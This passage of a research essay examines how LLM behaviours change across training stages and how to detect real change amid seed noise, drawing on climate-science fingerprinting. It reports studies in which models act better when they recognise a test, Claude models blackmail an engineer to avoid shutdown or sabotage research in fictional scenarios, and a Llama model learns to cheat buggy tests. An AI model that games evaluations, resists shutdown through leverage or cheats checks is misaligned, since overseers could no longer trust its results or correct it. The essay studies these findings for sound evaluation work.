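The order of Olmo's values changed considerably during instruction SFT and DPO, less during reasoning SFT, and least during RL. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* suggests that RL had little effect because it rewarded only answers whose correctness could be verified and involved no further preference tuning. Safety-related values, such as "trauma responsiveness", rose during SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples, then fell during DPO. As with *Value Drifts*, these results come from one run of each stage.

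Many of the values moved together, and the study traced much of this movement to how readily a model refuses. For some values, the sample answers that favoured the value most strongly were consistently refusals. A model could show respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining to help. A model that refuses more often will therefore score higher on many such values at once.

To measure the problem, the study gave each value a refusal score, the share of refusals among the sample answers most favourable to that value. It then compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Sun, Conmy and Engels report in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that most of the apparent change in hundreds of Olmo's values during DPO came from a lower tendency to refuse.

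The revised test uses queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, and none of the test's sample answers is a refusal. Value changes on the revised test still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. Values associated with safety therefore tend to change together even when the test gives models little reason to refuse, perhaps because these values reflect a more general tendency towards caution.

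Refusals could distort the comparison between models A and B in the same way. Suppose A declined to discuss 200 of the 1,000 false claims and B declined only 50. A would then have agreed with 120 of the 800 claims it discussed (15%) and B with 180 of 950 (19%). The gap would shrink from six points to four, and the other two points would come from B declining less often.

### Whether preference optimisation changes values

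Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation seldom changed what SFT had established. In Olmo, however, DPO changed the model's values considerably. Their explanation would account for this if Olmo's preference pairs differed in the values that changed, and many did. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, describes pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged answering.

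Bhalla and colleagues used DPO to train two Llama and two Olmo models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on Olmo's pairs, and the models then refused harmful requests less often. Bhatia and colleagues also used Llama models, so model family probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies. When Bhalla and colleagues changed the training reward to favour refusals of harmful requests, those refusals increased fairly consistently across the four models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they altered the training signal itself.

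However, the contrast within the pairs can't be the whole explanation. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Olmo's SFT model was also trained with DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The model became less safe, even though the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. The paper's explanation is that even the preferred answers were much less safe than those the model would have written itself. Another experiment used 16,000 of Olmo's own preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The contrast was equally large both times, but the swapped labels, which favoured refusal, changed the model's values more. The effect of a preference pair evidently depends on how the model behaved before training on it.

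Training on preference pairs can also increase a behaviour unrelated to their content. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RL. Many of Olmo's pairs consist of one answer from a large model and a worse one from a small model. DPO on these pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than DPO on pairs that GPT had judged. If neutral data can transfer the behaviour, as the title states, checking each pair for agreement with the user would not reveal the risk. For model B, the new preference pairs could still be the cause even if none mentioned a false claim.

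Bhatia and colleagues' experiment with synthetic pairs also changed two things at once. It increased the contrast in stance and concentrated the training on the tested topics, whereas an ordinary preference dataset covers many others. Some of the large effect of DPO may come from that concentration.

Finally, the two studies measure different behaviours. A model can become more willing to answer dangerous questions without changing its view of immigration. The studies' results may also agree more than their conclusions suggest. In *Value Drifts*, GPT-4o had to classify answers that avoid a stance as neutral, and 62% of a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat were refusals. Neutrality then fell in all nine cells of the preference-optimisation table. If many of the neutral answers at that point were refusals too, the models in *Value Drifts* may show the same decline in refusing that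 Sun and colleagues found in Olmo. Testing the models from each study on the other's questions would help settle this.

The contrast in preference data therefore explains a good part of the difference, and the choice of measure probably explains some of the rest. Neither result establishes a general law about preference optimisation.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it can distort comparisons between checkpoints because training may change it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and in 5% when it does. If a fine-tuning stage raises the share of test prompts that the model recognises from 10% to 60%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 18.5% to 11%, even though the model's behaviour in each situation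 hasn't changed.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that several kinds of training change how readily models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews findings that models mention being tested more often as RL proceeds, and that the rate rose sharply after RL aimed only at abilities. It also describes a comparison of 37 open models in which the ability to detect tests came from instruction tuning rather than size, and largely tracked the benchmark's format. DPO may also contribute, since Bhalla and colleagues found that it made a Llama model better at naming the dataset a question came from. Among released models, *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluation in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models.

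It is less clear how much recognising an evaluation affects a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recounts an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that had become more prominent during Sonnet 4.5's alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned evaluation less and misbehaved more. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) saw at most small effects on open models' answers when they inserted remarks about testing into the models' reasoning or removed them.

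The results may be mixed partly because models interpret the purpose of a test differently. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as an ability test than as a safety test. An average over both cases could hide two large effects in opposite directions.

Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on documents about the design of evaluations made models score as safer without the models mentioning a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring whether open models recognise tests and found that the results were barely correlated. A developer who reports that recognition stayed constant between two checkpoints should therefore say which measure they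 used.

The same paper recommends rewriting test prompts to look like real use, varying their templates and adding control prompts. For model B, this could mean embedding some of the false claims in ordinary requests, such as a letter to proofread. If B comes to agree more with the claims when they are simply listed, but not when they appear in letters, the change may be in how it responds to tests. As another precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before their test scenario was published. These models could not have read about the scenario, though they might still have noticed that it looked artificial.

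### A better score on one test

Even if a model doesn't recognise a test, a better score may reflect a narrow change. Kutasov and colleagues worked on what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In fictional scenarios, Claude models acting on their own sometimes did serious harm in pursuit of a goal, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of scenario, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

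The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios. This only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A developer who looked only at these scenarios would conclude that the problem was almost solved.

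A second dataset consisted of conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These conversations are quite unlike the test, because the AI is not in a dilemma itself and takes no actions. Training on 3 million tokens of them produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated assessment that covers a broader range of misbehaviour, while training on near-copies did not substantially reduce misbehaviour on that assessment.

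A released model showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such near-copies, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had changed the safety training. Because the two models also differ in other ways, the controlled comparison of datasets is the stronger evidence.

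When a score improves sharply at one checkpoint, the developer should therefore check whether that stage's training data resembled the test. If the developer of model B added examples of an assistant rejecting false claims, B might go back to agreeing with 120 or fewer of the 1,000 claims while still praising users' bad business plans. The behaviour vector should include both kinds of agreement, and the developer should keep examples of at least one kind out of the training data. Even then, as Kutasov and colleagues say of their own assessment, a finite set of tests can't rule out failures in situations nobody thought to include.

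## Estimating run-to-run noise and testing for a change

To detect a change in any entry of the behaviour vector, the developer must know how large the chance differences between runs usually are. These differences have several sources, and the easiest one to reduce is often not the largest.

### Sources of noise

If a test of agreement uses 500 false claims, another 500 equally suitable claims would give a slightly different agreement rate. The model also samples its answers, so it may accept a claim once and reject it the next time. Near the end of training, the score still changes slightly between checkpoints. Finally, training with a different seed would have produced a different model.

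Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions and the noise from sampling answers. For the score on one randomly chosen question,

total variance = variance of the average score between questions + average variance between answers to the same question

Two models can each agree with 20% of false claims but differ in where their variance comes from. One might always accept the same fifth of the claims and never the others, so all its variance is between claims. Another might accept each claim with probability 0.2, so all its variance is between repeated answers about the same claim. The total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both, but asking about each claim many times reduces the noise only for the second model.

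Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions across many benchmarks and found that answer noise was typically larger than question noise. Repeated answers to each question are therefore often worth collecting. These benchmarks all scored correctness, so the result may not hold for tests of values.

Adding questions doesn't average out noise from the training seed, because one seed produces one model and that model answers every question. If the seed happened to make the model more agreeable, its agreement will rise on many claims at once, and adding claims only measures that particular model more precisely. Wang points out that this is why the calculation for independent answers fails for training seeds. That calculation assumes that errors on N questions partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. At an agreement rate of 20%, a correlation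 across runs of only 0.01 between the results on any two claims gives a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs, even with many claims.

Wang's formula can be extended to several runs. If R runs of one recipe each answer the same N questions K times,

variance of the average rate = V_run / R + V_question / N + V_answer / (R × N × K)

V_run is the variance across runs of the rate each run would show with unlimited questions and answers. Only adding runs reduces its term in the formula. The formula omits a smaller term for questions that are easy for one run and hard for another, which shrinks as R × N grows. If the developer tests only the last checkpoint of each run, V_run also includes the noise between neighbouring checkpoints.

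### What more questions and more runs achieve

Suppose a recipe gives an average rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. To keep the arithmetic simple, each run gets its own 500 claims and answers each of them once. The questions and answers then contribute a variance of 0.16/500, which is 3.2 in squared percentage points, and the seed contributes 4² = 16. If the developer compares one run of this recipe with one run of another that is equally noisy, the standard error of the difference is

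√(2 × (16 + 3.2)) ≈ 6.2 points

| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| One run per recipe, 500 questions | 6.2 points |
| One run per recipe, 5,000 questions | 5.7 points |
| Three runs per recipe, 500 questions each | 3.6 points |

Using ten times as many questions barely reduces the error, and an unlimited number would reduce it by less than another 0.1 points. Using three runs per recipe nearly halves the error, with fewer questions in total.

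Giving both models the same questions also helps, because it cancels part of the question noise. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Without pairing the results by problem, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing them and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. But this gain applies to testing whether two particular models differ. Pairing doesn't remove seed noise, so in the example above, even perfect pairing could only reduce the standard error from 6.2 to 5.7 points.

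The same arithmetic applies to models A and B, which agreed with 12% and 18% of 1,000 false claims. Counting only the noise from questions and answers, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the six-point gap is almost four standard errors. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the standard error rises to 5.9, and the gap is about as large as one would expect from chance. The gap would be significant evidence of a difference between the recipes only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 1.8 points, which cannot be established by testing A and B alone.

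### Neighbouring checkpoints as a cheap substitute

Repeated training is expensive, so it would be useful to estimate run-to-run noise from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this in pretraining. They trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They compared the spread between models on each benchmark with the spread among the last checkpoints of a single run. The checkpoint spread correlated with the noise from starting weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86), where an R² of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

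The variation in scores across the last few checkpoints can therefore indicate which benchmarks will be noisy across seeds. It doesn't directly give the size of the seed noise, since the two can be strongly correlated and still differ by a constant factor. The evidence also comes from pretraining and from benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, so it may not hold for values during fine-tuning. Neighbouring checkpoints also share almost all of their training history, so if a run goes wrong early, its last checkpoints may all have similarly unusual scores.

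Heineman and colleagues also found ways to reduce noise without more training. One was to average the scores of the last checkpoints, which made small models' scores slightly more reliable for predicting which of two datasets would produce the better large model. On the average of all 30 benchmarks, the share of correct predictions rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

Replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probability the model gave to the correct answer produced a larger gain. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, the ratio of the spread between different models to the noise within a run rose from 2.0 to 41.8. A developer measuring agreement with false claims could similarly record the probability of an agreeing reply instead of counting agreements, though nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces seed noise for such behaviours.

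### What repeated fine-tuning runs have found

*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that repeated runs are still uncommon in large pretraining comparisons. The study used three seeds for nearly all of its own comparisons, with models of up to 3.1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning takes less compute, and several studies have measured its run-to-run noise directly.

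Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap in harmfulness among five models fine-tuned with different seeds. Part of this gap would appear even if the models had identical underlying rates, because each answers only 440 requests and samples its answers. The average range from this noise would be at most about 4.6 points, roughly half the gap. The rest probably reflects real differences between the models, although the researchers picked out this case because it was extreme. When they tested one model five times, its scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Still, fine-tuning reduced safety enough overall that the loss was easy to detect despite the noise.

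Smaller changes are harder to detect, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) discovered partway through the work described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They were fine-tuning models, including a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters, to reason in Greek, and had spent weeks interpreting accuracy differences between datasets and training recipes. They then trained one configuration with three random seeds and tested each model on 1,000 questions, always taking the most probable next token so that sampling added no noise.

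| Seed | Accuracy | Logic score | No answer in the requested form | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The 7.7-point range in accuracy was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. The spread also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary jitter, since two runs were nearly identical and one was much worse. The effect of a single seed change can have a specific explanation. In one of their models, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements correctly labelled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had begun to answer "unknown" instead. They regard this as a shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability.

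Noise can reverse the direction of an effect. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL to decide when an assistant should join a group conversation. To test how far the decision depended on the content of the model's written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral text of the same length, and counted how often the decision changed. If the content matters, cutting the reasoning off halfway should change fewer decisions than replacing all of it.

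They trained three models, rewarding only correct decisions. The difference between the two counts, as a share of all decisions, was +4.6 percentage points for one seed, −7.0 for another and +11.0 for the third. Each result was statistically significant when the researchers treated the test questions as the sample, with p-values of 0.02, 0.0015 and less than 0.000001. Someone who had only one of these models could have published a confident conclusion about the reward's effect, but its direction would have depended on the seed.

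Some training is less noisy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used RL to train models to write code. Across three seeds, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. But in one group of the larger models, the share of programs that exceeded their resource limits had a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

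Different behaviours of the same model can have very different noise levels. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all three of their Qwen models reasoned in Greek on practically every question. Some of that stability is automatic, since a rate near 100% can't vary much, but reasoning length, which had no such ceiling, also stayed within a fairly narrow range. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the change produced by one training method had a standard deviation of 12.0 points for sycophancy and 2.3 points for broad misbehaviour learned from a narrow task. These figures combine five base models with five seeds each, so they include differences between models as well as seed noise.

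*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found an even wider range with RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text. Across five seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on a task about duplicate questions and 18.2 points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Individual answers can also vary when average accuracy is fairly stable. On a task about word meanings, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, yet two models from different seeds disagreed on about 21% of the items. A developer who wants to know whether a model changed its answer to a particular question therefore needs a noise estimate for that question too.

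This supports estimating noise separately for each behaviour, model and training stage. Checking that the seed actually changes the training is also worthwhile. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a software bug stopped the seeds from having any effect, so three DPO runs all scored exactly 51.18%, which could be mistaken for evidence that DPO has no run-to-run noise.

### How many runs are enough

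Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of runs per recipe, n, needed to detect a difference Δ when the standard deviation between runs is σ:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs per recipe, and one of 3.2 points requires about 40, both more than they could run. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

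Three runs also give a very poor estimate of σ. The 95% interval for σ extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. With these limits in the formula, detecting a change of 6.3 points takes anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs. The interval also depends on the scores being normally distributed, which is doubtful if roughly one run in three collapses.

Combining evidence from several recipes can narrow the range. If a developer trains five recipes with three seeds each and can assume that the recipes are equally noisy, a within-recipe standard deviation of 4.4 points has an interval of about 3.1 to 7.7. Differences between the recipes' averages don't affect this estimate, because the calculation uses only the spread around each average.

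*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of models that process speech, found that the required number of runs ranged from 1 to 94, depending on the measure of unequal performance between groups of speakers and the size of the difference. The paper estimated spread from only six runs, and it treats 94 as meaning more runs than anyone will train.

If the standard deviation for models A and B were 4 points, detecting a six-point difference with 1,000 claims would take about 11 runs of each recipe. Those 22 runs would cost about $400,000 for SFT alone, at the price estimated earlier for Olmo 3. Smaller models are far cheaper to train. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a cost of roughly $705 for its whole comparison, which included about 232 training runs. But the noise measured in a small model may not match the noise in a large one. After fixing the bug, the same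 study found a much larger spread at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, whereas in *Correctness vs Efficiency* the larger models varied less.

### Testing with the run as the unit

A test for a difference between recipes should treat each training run as one observation, however many questions the model answered. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of RL with random rewards, does this because 200 test questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds".

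A permutation test is a simple way to do this. The developer reduces each run to one number, such as its rate of agreement, and calculates the difference between the two recipes' averages. If the recipe had no effect, any other way of assigning the labels "old recipe" and "new recipe" to the runs would have been just as likely. The developer therefore recalculates the difference for every assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

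In *Why2Speak*, for example, Mendi and Bent also trained three models with an extra reward meant to make decisions depend on the reasoning. These scored +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3 points, an average of 8.4, compared with 2.9 for the three models without the extra reward. The six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in 10 of these the difference between the averages is at least as large as the observed difference, so the p-value is 0.5. Mendi and Bent likewise concluded that the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the rewards.

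The number of possible assignments sets a lower limit on the p-value, however large the difference is:

| Runs per recipe | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

With three runs per recipe, a two-sided permutation test cannot reach the 5% level, even when the two groups don't overlap. A t-test can give a smaller p-value from the same data, but it assumes a normal distribution, and three runs are too few to check that assumption.

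Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, provide a case where the test does find a difference. They used RL to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems whose tests contained deliberate errors, so the model learned to cheat to pass them. As in earlier research, learning to cheat also made the model misbehave in unrelated situations. To try to prevent this, they first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described such cheating as acceptable. They scored each final model on ten measures of misbehaviour and averaged the results.

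The documents evidently made the problem worse. The four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the real division gave the largest difference. This makes the p-value 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest possible with these numbers of runs. When the researchers left out one of the ten measures, on which the documents had already increased misbehaviour before RL, the p-value was 0.016.

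Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the error bars in their main chart, which are based on test samples pooled across runs, can understate the variation between runs, so they added the run-level analysis. They describe a single document-trained model as the starting point for RL, so the test accounts for chance in the RL stage but not in the training on documents. A second model trained on the same documents with another seed might have responded differently to RL.

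Noise from early stages can be substantial. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) attribute 32% of the variance in how often their models failed to refuse harmful requests to the pretraining run, 19% to the post-training seed, and the rest to the choice of pretraining data. The developer of model B should therefore repeat midtraining, where the recipes first differ, and every later stage. Repeating only SFT and the later stages would support a conclusion about one midtraining checkpoint, but not about the new midtraining data in general.

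If runs of the two recipes share a starting checkpoint, the developer can compare them in pairs. The permutation test then swaps labels only within each pair, which removes the noise the pair shares. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses this kind of test for runs with the same seed. But five pairs allow only 32 label assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06, compared with 0.008 for five unpaired runs per recipe. Pairing is worthwhile only if the shared noise is large and there are enough pairs.

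### Testing many behaviours at once

When a behaviour vector contains many measures, some are likely to appear to change by chance. With 33 measures, as in Bhatia and colleagues' study of stances, we would expect one or two to show a significant difference at the 5% level even if nothing had changed.

Holm's correction, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies within groups of related tests, keeps the chance of any false alarm in a group below 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. If that passes, it compares the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. With 33 measures, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0015, which requires at least seven runs per recipe according to the table above. With five, no measure could pass, even if every run of the new recipe scored higher than every run of the old one on all 33.

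The developer can avoid much of this problem by naming a few main measures before looking at the results. For model B, these might be agreement with false claims and praise for bad business plans. The other measures can still suggest what to test next, but those tests need fresh runs.

Another option is to test the whole vector at once. For each assignment of labels, one divides the difference on every measure by that measure's noise and records only the largest result. The p-value is the share of assignments whose largest result is at least as large as the one from the true labels. Because the test makes a single comparison, five runs per recipe can still give a p-value of 0.008. It also accounts for measures that move together, such as the many values in Olmo 3 that changed with its readiness to refuse, whereas Holm's correction treats these as if each could raise a separate false alarm.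 Climate scientists go further and use the covariance of the noise to weight each measure.

### What a single run can support

With one run of each recipe, the developer can still describe the two models accurately. Model B agrees with 18% of claims of this kind, give or take 2.4 points. Someone deciding whether to use B may need only this estimate.

Testing the same model repeatedly doesn't show how a model from another training run would behave. *SHARD* (2026) lacked the resources to retrain every model with several seeds, so it sampled answers from fixed models five times. The paper acknowledges that this measures only sampling noise and is no substitute for retraining.

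*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, argues that one seed can be enough if the results within the run show that seed noise must be small, for example because they vary little between prompts and settings. Its example is a measure of how efficiently a model generates text. The argument is reasonable for describing one model, but weak for bounding seed noise, because a seed can shift the results on all prompts together. For example, Mendi and Bent's runs all gave significant results on their test questions, yet contradicted each other. The guide does not apply its exception to claims about the effect of training.

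If the noise is already known from similar experiments, a single pair of runs can be informative. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* requires two single runs to differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2). For a standard deviation of 4 points, the threshold is about 11 points, and noise from the test questions raises it slightly. The six-point gap between A and B is well below this threshold, but the 38-point gap that Bhatia and colleagues saw during SFT would easily exceed it.

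The developer could also repeat only the old recipe. Suppose 19 new runs of A's recipe all agree with fewer false claims than B does. If B had come from the same distribution, it would have had a 1 in 20 chance of agreeing with the most false claims, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05. But the selection bias described earlier applies, because users' complaints led the developer to test B. Testing a new run of B's recipe instead would avoid that bias.

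### Control runs and large ensembles

Comparing one model with many runs of an unchanged recipe closely resembles how climate scientists detect change in the one Earth they can observe. They estimate internal variability with a control run, a long simulation in which the forcings stay constant, usually at pre-industrial levels. They cut the simulation into periods as long as the observed record and calculate the trend in each. A 1,000-year control run contains 20 separate 50-year periods. If the observed 50-year trend is larger than all 20 simulated trends, the same reasoning as for model B gives a p-value of 1/21, or just under 5%.

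Researchers also use large ensembles, often of 30 to 100 runs. Every run uses the same climate model and the same changing forcings, but starts from a slightly different state, sometimes with temperatures that differ only by a rounding error. The average over the runs estimates the response to the forcings, and the spread around it estimates the internal variability. An ensemble can also show whether the variability changes as the climate warms, which a control run with constant forcings cannot.

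Training runs with different seeds correspond to a large ensemble in climate science, but nothing in training corresponds well to a control run. Climate scientists can divide a control run into many samples because, once the simulated climate has settled, its statistics stay roughly the same from century to century. A model in training keeps changing, and its later checkpoints depend on what happened earlier in the run. The spread among the last checkpoints is the nearest substitute, with the limits already described.

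Developers have one advantage over climate scientists, who have to assume that their simulated variability is realistic and can check this only against a short observed record, which the forcings have also affected. A developer who repeats a recipe can measure the noise of the actual training process, provided that the hardware and software haven't changed in ways that matter. However, developers usually have closer to three runs than to 50. They could build a larger collection over time by keeping every repeated run of an unchanged recipe, and testing all of them again whenever they add a new measure to the behaviour vector.

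## How climate science separates causes by their patterns

Control runs and ensembles can show that the climate has changed by more than internal variability would explain. Climate scientists can then estimate how much each forcing contributed, because forcings have different effects in different places and at different times. Greenhouse gases, for example, warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, while a brighter sun would warm both. Aerosols, fine particles largely from burning coal and oil, have cooled the northern hemisphere more than the southern. The pattern expected from one forcing is called its fingerprint. The standard method, optimal fingerprinting, finds the combination of fingerprints that best matches the observations.

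### Giving less weight to noisy measurements

The method goes back to Klaus Hasselmann. A climate record may contain thousands of numbers, such as temperatures at many places and dates. *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (Hasselmann, 1993) explains why researchers should not test only whether the whole record looks unusual. Most of the ways the record can vary have nothing to do with the forcing, and their combined noise can hide even a strong signal. Researchers therefore have to specify the expected pattern beforehand, usually from a climate model, so that only its size is unknown.

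One could then measure how strongly the observations resemble the pattern, giving the most weight to the places where the model predicts the largest change. Hasselmann showed that this doesn't generally give the best ratio of signal to noise. The best weights are

f = C⁻¹g

where g is the expected pattern and C is the covariance matrix of internal variability, which contains the noise variance of every measurement and the covariance of every pair. (Hasselmann called the weights f the fingerprint, but the word has since come to mean mainly the pattern g.) If the noise in different measurements is independent, the formula simply divides each expected change by that measurement's noise variance.

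Suppose a model predicts 1°C of warming in each of two regions. Internal variability has a standard deviation of 0.1°C in the first and 0.5°C in the second, and the observed warming is 0.9°C and 1.6°C. A plain average gives an estimate of 1.25 times the predicted warming, with a standard error of 0.25. The optimal weights are 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the noisier region has only a little influence. With these weights, the estimate is 0.93 with a standard error of 0.10.

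Correlated noise also makes some patterns easier to detect than others. If two regions each have a noise variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because El Niño warms both together, their average has a variance of 0.95, but half the difference between them has a variance of only 0.05. A forcing that warms one region more than the other is therefore much easier to detect than one that warms both equally. The IPCC's *Optimal Fingerprint Methods* (2001) describes this as looking away from the direction of highest internal variability.

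The gain from optimal weights can be modest. In an early application, *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method* (1996), the weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 to 30% in most cases. The study put the probability that natural variability had caused the observed warming at less than 2.5 to 5%. It didn't attribute the warming to greenhouse gases alone, because that would have required knowing how the climate responds to other forcings, such as the sun, volcanoes and aerosols.

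### The regression

Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, treated the problem as a linear regression, which can handle several forcings at once. The observed change is a sum of fingerprints, each multiplied by an unknown scaling factor, plus internal variability:

y = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₘβₘ + ν = Xβ + ν

Here y is the list of observed changes, xᵢ is the fingerprint of forcing i, βᵢ is its scaling factor, and ν is internal variability with covariance C. A scaling factor of 1 means the forcing had exactly the simulated effect, and 0.5 means it had half that effect. The equation assumes that the effects of the forcings add up without interacting.

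Ordinary least squares would choose the scaling factors that minimise the sum of the squared differences between y and Xβ. This is inefficient when some measurements are noisier than others or their noise is correlated. The solution is to multiply everything by a matrix P that gives the noise equal variances and no correlations, so that PCPᵀ is the identity matrix and PᵀP = C⁻¹. Statisticians call this step pre-whitening. The sum to minimise becomes

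r² = (Py − PXβ)ᵀ(Py − PXβ) = (y − Xβ)ᵀC⁻¹(y − Xβ)

Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

XᵀC⁻¹(y − Xβ) = 0

and solving for β gives the generalised least-squares estimate and its variance:

β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

variance of β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹

Each row of XᵀC⁻¹ contains Hasselmann's weights for one forcing, and applying them to the observations gives a score for that forcing. The scores overlap because greenhouse warming also affects the aerosol score. The factor (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹ removes this overlap.

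An invented example shows how the separation works. The simulations give the following changes, and the noise in each hemisphere is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1°C.

| | North (°C) | South (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases alone | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Aerosols alone | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Observed | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Only one pair of scaling factors reproduces both observations: 1.0 for greenhouse gases (95% interval 0.72 to 1.28) and 0.9 for aerosols (0.20 to 1.60). Averaged over the two hemispheres, greenhouse gases contributed 1.05 ± 0.30°C and aerosols −0.32 ± 0.25°C. Their sum, 0.74 ± 0.14°C, is more certain than either part, as in the estimates by Forster et al.

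The two causes can be separated only because their fingerprints differ in shape. If aerosols had cooled the north by 0.6°C and the south by 0.45°C, their fingerprint would be the greenhouse fingerprint multiplied by −0.5. Stronger greenhouse warming combined with stronger aerosol cooling would then fit the observations exactly as well, and no weighting could separate the two causes.

### From simulations to scaling factors

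Researchers begin by running climate models with one forcing, or one group of forcings, changing at a time. They average many such runs to reduce the internal variability in each fingerprint. *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2026) analyses global temperature from 1966 to 2020 using 43 runs for greenhouse gases, 42 for aerosols and 40 for natural forcings.

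They estimate the noise covariance from 181 control runs. This is fairly easy for the global average, because they divide the record into 11 five-year means, and a covariance matrix for 11 numbers has only 66 distinct entries. A regional analysis may have 1,000 numbers, whose covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct entries. If there are fewer control samples than measurements, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because the samples show no variation in some directions. Control samples used to be scarcer. According to the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001, control simulations at the time lasted between 300 and about 2,000 years, so even the longest contained only 40 separate 50-year periods.

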